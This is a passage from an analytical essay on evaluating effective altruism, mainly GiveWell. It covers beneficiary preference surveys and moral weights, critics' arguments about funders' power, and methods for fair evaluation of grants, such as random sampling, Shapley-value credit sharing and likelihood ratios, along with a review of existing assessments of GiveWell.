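With both methods, the people interviewed valued lives more highly, relative to income, than GiveWell's staff did. They also put young children ahead of adults, while the staff had done the reverse. Redfern and colleagues conclude that people in poor countries may value their lives more than economists assume when they scale down figures from rich countries.

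The size of the difference is much less certain. In the choices between programmes, 38% of people always saved the children, even against cash transfers worth $10 million, and 8% always chose the cash. The figure of 318 depends heavily on how an analyst treats these people. The vaccine question required a grasp of small probabilities, but only 34% of people could say whether 1 in 100 is a bigger risk than 2 in 1,000. In early pilots, people would pay only about twice as much for a vaccine 30 times as effective. Some may also have given the answer that sounded kinder. In practice, people in poor countries spend little on preventive medicine, although this may be because they doubt that it works.

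### How much the answers counted

After the survey, GiveWell set the value of averting any death at 100. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) traces this figure to the staff's 47 and a survey figure of 230, the average of 143 and 318. This is equivalent to giving the survey about 29% of the weight and the staff 71% (0.29 × 230 + 0.71 × 47 ≈ 100). The change had little effect on where GiveWell recommended sending money that year.

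GiveWell then asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages, and gave their answers 60% of the weight in setting a value for each age. GiveWell (2025) now values preventing a newborn's death at 84, a five-year-old's at 134, a forty-year-old's at 86 and that of someone over 80 at 12. It acknowledges that the donors were not very diverse and knew little about the lives in question, and it calls the whole approach unsatisfactory, a set of ad hoc projects without a clear rationale. In a 2020 working document, GiveWell wrote that it did not believe the survey had produced a "true, credible set" of preferences. These are fair reasons to discount the survey, but donors choosing between the deaths of strangers face most of the same problems.

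Saving children's lives scores higher than giving cash under all of these weights, so the choice of weights does not change GiveWell's main decision. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* estimates that $10,000 could double consumption for about 15 very poor people for a year, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. The cash is worth 15 units, or 45 to 60 if the later, higher estimate of the value of cash transfers is right. The two lives are worth 94 units on the staff's old weights, about 250 on today's and 636 on the survey's highest figure. The weights could, however, determine whether GiveWell funds programmes that raise incomes more efficiently than cash does. It funds few of these, and says that doubling the value it places on income would bring some of them above its funding bar.

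GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* describes a later grant of $299,083 to test better ways of asking beneficiaries about their preferences. That is less than 0.1% of the $418 million GiveWell granted over roughly the same year. GiveWell estimated a 70% chance that it would fund a new full survey afterwards, but only a 15% chance that such a survey would change its main ratio by more than half.

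IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports on the pilots in Kenya and India. Roughly a quarter of the Kenyan sample still refused to give up a child's life for any number of cash transfers, and the new techniques did not make answers more consistent. Nearly everyone refused to choose cash over access to contraception for a young woman. IDinsight suggests that future studies let people deliberate together, as villages do when they make real decisions. Discussion could produce more considered answers, but it might give the most weight to whoever usually dominates village meetings.

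Surveying people about their values is different from talking to them about a programme. In its first lookbacks, GiveWell admitted that it had "underinvested in speaking directly with local stakeholders", meaning officials and experts in the places it funds. It has since held more of these conversations and visited programmes more often. Talking to a health ministry may prevent mistakes like the abrupt exits from two Nigerian states, but it does not show what mothers in those states think. GiveWell also wrote in 2020 that people from low- and middle-income countries were not well represented on its staff.

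### Who can object?

People who use a charity's clinic cannot vote out its donors as they could a minister who runs bad public clinics. Wenar's proposal for a complaints procedure starts from this imbalance. In the *Boston Review* in 2015, the political scientist Emily Clough argued that when a charity opens a better service, the more determined families leave the public one. The state then receives fewer complaints, and the families who remain have less power to demand improvements. A programme can therefore help everyone it reaches while weakening the only institution that local people can hold to account.

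Her point applies most to charities that replace state services, and GiveWell's top charities mostly do not. Even so, a ministry that plans its malaria work around foreign grants may pay more attention to the funder than to patients.

In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, calls the movement's rating groups "king-makers" in animal advocacy. She writes that they promote some organisations, help to defund others and press the rest to change their missions to fit the ratings, and that advocates often mute their objections for fear of losing funders. If she is right, a funder will hear less criticism as its share of a field grows, and may mistake this for agreement. Her deeper claim is that the movement succeeds because it suits the political and economic institutions that cause some of the harms it treats. That is harder to test, since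 a donor who buys nets can also vote for different institutions.

The strongest reply to these critics is that many of the people surveyed, when asked to allocate money for their own communities, chose to save children, which is where GiveWell sends most of its money. GiveWell also occasionally funds cash transfers, which leave recipients freer than any other aid to decide what they need. But agreeing with a funder's choices doesn't give people the power to change them. GiveWell publishes a tool that recalculates its rankings using the user's own values, but it built the tool for donors.

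Most of the criticism in late 2026 was about power. Gyauch-Lewis, for example, charged in the *New Republic* that the movement serves Silicon Valley's elite. Scharpf, an economist writing in *Fortune*, complained that the movement takes credit for other people's work. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who won the Nobel prize in 2019, were running trials of anti-poverty programmes years before effective altruism existed. Who came first doesn't affect whether the money goes to the right places, but Scharpf's own career offers a useful contrast. She worked with women in Rwanda to make affordable menstrual pads from banana-tree fibre, a product that came from asking what kept them out of school and work. She also suggests that clever people in Silicon Valley turn to problems close to home, which is the kind of partiality that giving everyone's interests equal weight rules out.

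Singer published his defence in October, before Scharpf's article, in response to the Trump administration, whose cuts to foreign aid, he noted, have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. He credited tens of thousands of people with directing $1.4 billion, through evaluators such as GiveWell, to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to a government that objects to helping foreigners, but not to a critic who asks why so few people control the money. Coefficient Giving alone had committed over $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations by the end of 2025, so a large part of the total Singer credited to ordinary givers probably came from one couple.

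Coefficient Giving sees some of this danger. Its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says that it wants the field to depend less on any single funder, partly to reduce groupthink. Coefficient Giving offers up to $10 million to develop an idea for a new fund and from $10 million to more than $50 million to launch one, and wants each fund to attract other donors. One manager would be accountable for solving a defined problem, with the budget and authority to do it. That manager will answer only to the donors unless the funds also give patients or villagers a way to remove them.

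## What would a fair evaluation require?

A fair evaluator must set rules for choosing and judging cases before looking at the results. Most published judgements of effective altruism start instead from a few cases the writer picked. Critics pick the FTX fraud or the manor house near Oxford, and defenders pick bed nets. Villagers cannot dismiss a fund manager, so they depend on someone else to find out what the money the manager granted did.

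### Which projects count

Effective altruists have paid for some projects, advised people about others and only praised the rest. Coefficient Giving paid for the chlorine dispensers. GiveWell advised donors to support VillageReach, and 80,000 Hours advised students to earn to give. The movement had no part in the deworming campaign that led to riots in Tanzania, though MacAskill later praised programmes of that kind. A critic who counts praise as much as money can blame the movement for anything one of its writers ever admired. Counting only grants, however, would leave out almost all of the movement's connection to FTX.

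An evaluator can avoid both problems by counting grants in full and advice only for the donations it prompted, which for VillageReach came to over $2 million. Praise that prompted no donations may be evidence about the author's judgement, but it adds nothing to the total.

A fair evaluation would consider each project's size, because arguments often give small and large projects equal space. The dispenser grant was about 30 times what VillageReach received. VillageReach, No Lean Season and the dispensers together received about $78 million, less than a fifth of what GiveWell granted in the year to January 2026.

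Weighting by money can also make a record look worse. Two of the six GiveWell grants with both a forecast and a later estimate did worse than forecast. Without the Tanzanian grant, the other five total about $113 million, and 62% of that went to the two that fell short, mostly to the dispenser grant.

### The decision and the result

A good bet can still fail, so an evaluator who looks only at results will favor lucky funders over careful ones. GiveWell defends the dispenser grant as the right decision given what it knew in 2022.

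Adam Salisbury, who led five of the lookbacks, drew a useful distinction between predictable and unpredictable setbacks in GiveWell's June 2026 webinar. Covid disrupted the pneumonia grant in Tanzania, and GiveWell had to add about $1 million. He doubts anyone could have predicted the disruption. A presidential election in Kenya delayed a malaria vaccine programme, and he thinks GiveWell should have anticipated the delay.

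"What it knew" also leaves out what a funder could have learned cheaply. The dispensers show how much this matters.

1. About $40 million of the grant was for running the programme in Uganda and Malawi.
2. GiveWell now thinks a renewal there would do about twice as much good as cash. At its usual bar of eight times, the same $40 million would do as much good as giving away an extra $240 million in cash (40 × 6).
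3. The independent survey cost about $0.9 million, which could have done $7.2 million worth of good at the same bar.
4. An early survey was therefore worth buying if there was more than a 3% chance of so bad a result (7.2 ÷ 240).

If the survey had come in time to redirect only half the money, the threshold would have been 6%. Evidence Action was already running about 29,000 dispensers before the grant, so surveyors could have tested the water in homes near them. Few people could have been 94% sure that the charity had counted its users correctly. The grant may have been reasonable, but making it without a survey was a mistake, even given what GiveWell knew at the time.

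To judge a decision this way, an evaluator needs the reasons the funder wrote down before the results came in. GiveWell expects to publish a page on every grant it recommends. According to the list of mistakes on its website, in November 2025 it had still not published pages for 22 grants approved more than three months earlier, including eight approved more than six months earlier.

### How often do other funders fail?

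Whether two disappointing grants out of six is a bad record depends on how often similar projects fail. Mother Jones' *Most Studies of Social Interventions Are Pretty Worthless* describes the economist Eva Vivalt's analysis of programmes in poor countries, such as small loans and cash transfers. The typical study's result differed from the average of earlier, similar studies by almost 100%. If earlier trials of a teaching method raised test scores by 10 points on average, the next result is about as likely to fall outside the range from 0 to 20 as inside it. Small trials run by charities often looked promising, but the effects shrank considerably when governments expanded the programmes, a pattern that No Lean Season followed.

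American schools provide a harsher comparison. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, a non-profit that promoted randomised trials, reviewed the trials that the US Education Department had commissioned since 2002 and found that only 11 of the 90 programmes had clear positive effects. By contrast, the World Bank's evaluators have generally rated about 70% or more of its finished projects at least "moderately satisfactory".

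These numbers differ so much partly because they measure different things. Researchers in a trial check whether pupils did better than they would have done without the programme. The Bank's evaluators check whether a project met its own objectives, which it can do even if the same improvement would have happened without it. GiveWell checks its grants against its own forecasts. Vitamin A in Nigeria fell far short of its forecast, yet in some states it still did more good than GiveWell requires of a new grant.

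GiveWell should fail less often than the American schools programme did, because it mostly funds programmes that already have good trials behind them. The fairest comparison would be with another funder that also chose tested programmes and checked them as thoroughly. Hassenfeld told the webinar that, as far as he knew, such reviews were extremely rare. The World Bank's evaluation group has reported to its board for decades, so they are less rare among public institutions, but few private funders publish anything similar. A funder that never checks will report no failures, so a simple count would make it look better than GiveWell. An evaluator could avoid this problem by sending the same surveyors to both funders' projects.

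### Which cases, and who judges them?

GiveWell chose its first two lookbacks because enough time had passed, the findings could inform upcoming decisions, and the grants were large or otherwise important. These are good reasons for a funder that wants to learn, but they favour programmes it may fund again, and a funder is more likely to continue with programmes that seem to be working. Choosing places because they had problems biases the sample in the other direction. In the Congo, GiveWell sent interviewers mainly to places where net campaigns had run into difficulties, so the stories they collected of log rafts and favouritism don't show how common such problems are.

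*Epistemics (Part 2: Examples)* (Eevee, 2023), a forum post, relays the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that effective altruists sometimes use striking examples in misleading ways. He argues that a closer look at these examples often weakens the case they were meant to support.

A random draw removes this choice. An evaluator who wants the sample to reflect where the money went can make each grant's chance of selection proportional to its size, so a $60 million grant is 60 times as likely to be picked as a $1 million one. The sample also has to be large enough. Even if GiveWell had picked its six grants at random, two disappointments would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%. If the true rate were 30%, a random sample of 100 grants would usually contain between 21 and 39 failures.

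The right time to evaluate a grant depends on what it is meant to achieve. Julie Faller, the GiveWell programme director, said that a programme which delivers nets or medicines directly can be judged soon after the money runs out. If the aim is for a government to take over the work, the evaluator has to wait to see whether health workers keep doing it.

GiveWell's own staff carry out its lookbacks. They have published unwelcome results, but they share the assumptions behind the original forecasts, which outsiders would be more likely to question. Outside evaluators should choose the sample themselves and be free to publish without the funder's consent, which METR could not do when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Some of them also need to visit the projects, because nobody could have discovered the problem with the dispensers by reading GiveWell's spreadsheet.

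### Sharing the credit

Suppose two donors fund a clinic that could not have opened without both of them, and it saves ten lives. If either donor had refused, all ten people would have died, so each donor made a difference of ten lives. Both can truthfully say so in their annual reports, but adding their figures gives a total of twenty lives when the clinic saved ten.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a rule from game theory that avoids this. The evaluator lists every order in which the donors could have joined, calculates how much each donor adds on joining, and averages that donor's contribution across all the orders.

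- If Ann gives first, nothing happens until Ben gives. Ann adds 0 lives and Ben adds 10.
- If Ben gives first, Ben adds 0 and Ann adds 10.
- Each donor's average is 5, and the two averages add up to the ten lives saved.

This average is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It also corrects the opposite error of giving people too little credit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so the world would still have had it if either had never lived. Neither made a difference on his own, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

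The rule for assigning credit can affect what donors do. In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If both want to make the biggest difference, they choose the joint project because each can claim all 15 units, even though the separate projects would produce 20 in total. If they share credit, each gets credit for only 7.5 units from the joint project, so they choose the separate ones.

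Animal Charity Evaluators' *Influenced Giving Reports* estimate that the evaluator influenced at least $59 million in donations between January 2019 and March 2025, and that its recommended charities would not otherwise have received $28 million of that. If each party counts all the money the charities would not have received without it, the evaluator can claim $28 million and the donors, taken as one group, the full $59 million. These claims total $87 million, although the charities received $59 million. The Shapley value gives the evaluator half of the $28 million, or $14 million, and the donors the remaining $45 million.

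The same problem affects counts of lives saved. Sempere imagines that saving a life requires the Against Malaria Foundation to hand out nets, GiveWell to research the charity, Peter Singer to popularise it and a donor to give $5,000. Without the donor, the life would not have been saved, so the donor saved a life for $5,000. But if each of the others also spent $5,000, the life cost $20,000 in total, and saving another would cost another $20,000.

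Programmes can also overlap. In its list of mistakes, GiveWell admits that it had not accounted for children who might be saved by either vitamin A or the antibiotic azithromycin. By its rough estimate, this could make its value for vitamin A about 20% too high where both programmes run.

A weakness of sharing credit is that the result depends on whom the evaluator counts as a separate party. Sempere describes a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders and gets 500,000 more people vaccinated in an Indian state. If the government counts as one party, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the evaluator splits the government into ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each. The charity still looks much cheaper than the government, whose cost is about $17 per vaccination, but its own cost has risen more than fivefold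 even though it did nothing differently. An evaluator therefore has to decide on the list of parties before calculating credit.

Shared credit is also a poor guide to where to give. Suppose a donor with $5,000 can fund either a project that would save three lives but that someone else is 99.9% certain to fund anyway, or a project that would save one life and has no other donor. Dividing the credit equally credits the donor with 1.5 lives for the first project and one for the second. But funding the first adds only about 0.003 lives on average, so the second is better. GiveWell is right to use counterfactual impact when it advises donors, but shared credit is the right measure for adding up what a whole movement has achieved. When Singer credits the movement's donors with over 340,000 lives, the health ministries and charities that delivered the nets and medicines could claim many of the same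 lives.

### The same rule for harm

Wenar's demand that credit and blame go together also requires dividing both by the same rule. Sempere imagines ten people who each publish a copy of a dangerous AI model, where the first copy causes all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, and by that reasoning nobody caused the damage. The Shapley value instead assigns a tenth of it to each person.

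Moskovitz makes a similar argument when he says OpenAI would have got going without Open Philanthropy's $30 million. He may be right, but if every early backer can say the same, then by that reasoning none of them helped start the race to build powerful AI. Coefficient Giving lists new housing laws among its grantees' wins, although others might have won them anyway. If it takes a share of the credit for those laws, it should also take a share of the blame for any harm from companies that others might have funded anyway.

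A share of this kind measures how much someone's actions contributed, not how guilty they are. Bankman-Fried needed early lenders, employees and investors to build FTX, so an evaluator can divide the losses among all of them for accounting purposes. But only he, or he and a few colleagues, decided to deceive customers, and dividing the losses does not make him less guilty.

### What does a reversal show?

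GiveWell's supporters cite its reversals as proof of good reasoning, while its critics cite them as proof that it had been overconfident. A likelihood ratio can help decide between these explanations. It is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither.

| Funder | Chance that a recommendation is wrong | Chance that it finds out and admits it | Chance of a public reversal |
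|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Overconfident | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Never checks | 50% | 4% | 2% |

A public reversal is nine times as likely from the careful funder as from the one that never checks (18 ÷ 2), so it is good evidence that a funder checks. But it is only 1.2 times as likely from the careful funder as from the overconfident one (18 ÷ 15). Someone who thought the funder equally likely to be careful or overconfident before the reversal should raise the chance that it is careful only from 50% to 55%.

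The details of the reversal can be more useful. Suppose a similar fault appears again ten years later, which happens to 10% of careful funders and 30% of overconfident ones. That gives a ratio of one third, so the combined ratio is 1.2 × 1/3 = 0.4, and the chance that the funder is careful drops to 29%. If the funder also arranged the check that exposed the fault, and careful funders do this twice as often as overconfident ones, the combined ratio rises to 0.8 and the chance to 44%. Different made-up numbers would give different answers, but how a fault came to light and whether it recurred would usually matter more than the reversal itself.

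| | VillageReach | No Lean Season | Chlorine dispensers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the fault | GiveWell's staff, from the charity's raw data and later national surveys | University researchers, in a trial the charity helped to run | Researchers studying a different question, then independent surveyors |
| Time from recommendation to reversal | 3 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| Money involved | over $2 million | about $11 million raised | up to $64.7 million |
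| Was the lesson kept? | Partly | Not for the dispensers | Yes for water grants, partly elsewhere |

No Lean Season comes out best, because Evidence Action had already arranged a proper test when GiveWell recommended the programme. VillageReach cost the least, but GiveWell asked for the raw data only after most of the money had been paid out. The dispensers come out worst, because they involved the most money and took the longest. Neither Evidence Action nor GiveWell applied the lesson of No Lean Season to them, and Evidence Action expanded them from 2022 with no outside check on how many people used them. The first warning came from a study of something else, though GiveWell had helped to pay for it.

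For both VillageReach and the dispensers, GiveWell relied on data that the charity had collected about itself. VillageReach's figures held up fairly well, and GiveWell's main error was to assume that the charity had caused the improvement. For the dispensers, the figures themselves were wrong. In 2012 GiveWell resolved to ask charities for the raw data behind important charts, but this lesson was too narrow. It would not have caught the dispenser error, because the raw data were the surveyors' own records of which households' water was pink.

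In its account of the VillageReach errors, GiveWell wrote that other funders and charities had told it in 2009 and 2010 that it was already digging deep enough. It believed its research had since improved enough to address each problem. Fourteen years later, Hassenfeld described Evidence Action's monitoring as very strong compared with the vast majority of what is available. He was probably right, but most charities collect poor data, so being better than average did not make the monitoring good enough to support a $65 million grant. Faller drew a broader lesson in the webinar, that "it really matters what people are doing" and not only what the written procedure is.

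GiveWell has paid for outside surveys of its water grants and raised doubts about Helen Keller Intl's own coverage surveys, and the charity has begun to change its methods. The reversals are good evidence that GiveWell checks its work and admits what it finds, but also evidence that it trusted charities' own figures too much for more than a decade.

### Reviews that already exist

GiveWell's list of mistakes has 11 major entries and 32 smaller ones, ranging from the founders' anonymous promotion of GiveWell on other people's blogs in 2007 to poor phone lines. The list is unusually frank, but as updated in November 2025 it had no entry for VillageReach, No Lean Season or the dispensers. GiveWell says it lists preventable mistakes that may have affected its decisions and led it to make changes. VillageReach seems to meet that standard, but GiveWell covered it in a separate post. The dispenser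 surveys came out after the update, so GiveWell may still add that case.

Some of the most useful entries are about errors in GiveWell's research. In one case, nobody had checked the data against common sense, and GiveWell's model implied that the rotavirus vaccine prevented almost no deaths from diarrhoea in India, although a trial there had found that it cut severe stomach illness by 54%. Other errors came to light through GiveWell's "red teaming", in which staff look for faults in their colleagues' work. For example, GiveWell had assumed that 5% of people in the Congo would get a bed net without a campaign. The true figure for children under three may be 25% to 50%, which would lower the estimated value of the nets by 15% to 30%. GiveWell also admits that for years it did not consult outside experts often enough.

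Giving What We Can, the pledge organisation, relies on charity evaluators' research instead of assessing charities directly, so it assesses the evaluators to decide which to trust. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) describes six such assessments. In *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024), Giving What We Can declined to rely on a global health fund run by Founders Pledge because it could not conclude that the fund was competitive with GiveWell.

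When Giving What We Can assessed GiveWell again in 2025, it checked three pieces of GiveWell's work, one on vitamin A and two on smaller grants (*Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, 2025). It concluded that GiveWell maintains high standards, and kept sending all of its own global health fund to GiveWell. It spent about 20 researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, including planning and correspondence. That is enough time to check whether a spreadsheet makes sense, but not to do fieldwork such as testing the water in 160 villages.

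The same round included the Happier Lives Institute. The assessors applied the assumptions that the institute had used for one charity to its earlier estimate for bed nets. The nets then looked about as good as the institute's own top recommendations, though the figure was very uncertain. Giving What We Can decided not to rely on the institute yet, and called the decision unusually difficult. The institute replied that the assessors had compared it directly with GiveWell, the leader in the field. Such a comparison is a sensible way to choose between two evaluators, but GiveWell would pass it even if both were wrong.

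Giving What We Can is a separate organisation, but it was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism from 2016 to 2020. It has also made large mistakes. In 2023 it found that it had overstated its members' donations by $96 million because one recurring gift was wrongly recorded. The error had appeared on its front page, but had not affected its estimates of its own impact.

David Thorstad, who mainly writes academic papers but also has a blog, is the most independent of these reviewers. He criticizes the movement's standards of evidence. An academic journal sends a paper to anonymous specialists, who can ask for changes or recommend that the editors reject it. Effective altruists publish much of their most influential work on blogs and forums, where criticism comes after publication and often from people without training in the subject. Open Philanthropy did commission outside reviews of some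 reports, but Thorstad says the authors usually knew who the reviewers were, and the reviewers couldn't stop publication. He thinks reviewers who want to stay on good terms with a rich foundation will soften their criticism.

Thorstad supports his case with research showing that projects scored highly by reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health later produced more papers and citations. That shows that reviewers can predict which work other scientists will use, but not that they can predict which work is true. The Kenyan deworming study went through peer review and still contained the errors that the London team found 11 years later. A good reviewer would probably have asked VillageReach why vaccination had also risen in Niassa. No reviewer would have found the fault in the dispenser data, because it could be seen only in the villages. Thorstad admits that his own blog posts take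 about four hours each and that nobody vets them.

| Requirement | GiveWell's list of mistakes | Giving What We Can's assessments | Thorstad's criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all projects, weighted by money | No | No | No |
| Judges decisions on what was known then | Partly | Partly | No |
| Compares with others | No | Yes, with other evaluators | Yes, with academic research |
| Chooses cases at random | No | No | No |
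| Uses outside assessors | A few experts | Yes, but from the same movement | Yes |
| Shares credit and harm by one rule | No | No | No |

A better review would cost little compared with the grants. Evaluating 20 randomly chosen GiveWell grants, and spending as much on each as GiveWell spent on the survey in Uganda and Malawi, would cost about $18 million. That is less than 2% of what GiveWell expects to grant in 2026, and most grants would need less. If GiveWell paid the evaluators and could cancel their contract, they would have the same reason to be kind that Thorstad describes. GiveWell could avoid this by paying the full sum in advance to an organisation that chooses the evaluators and publishes whatever they find.

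Surveyors would be of little use for most of Coefficient Giving's grants on AI or changes in the law. An evaluator of those grants would have to judge the reasons and forecasts that staff wrote before each one. Coefficient Giving would first have to release them, including the ones that now look mistaken.
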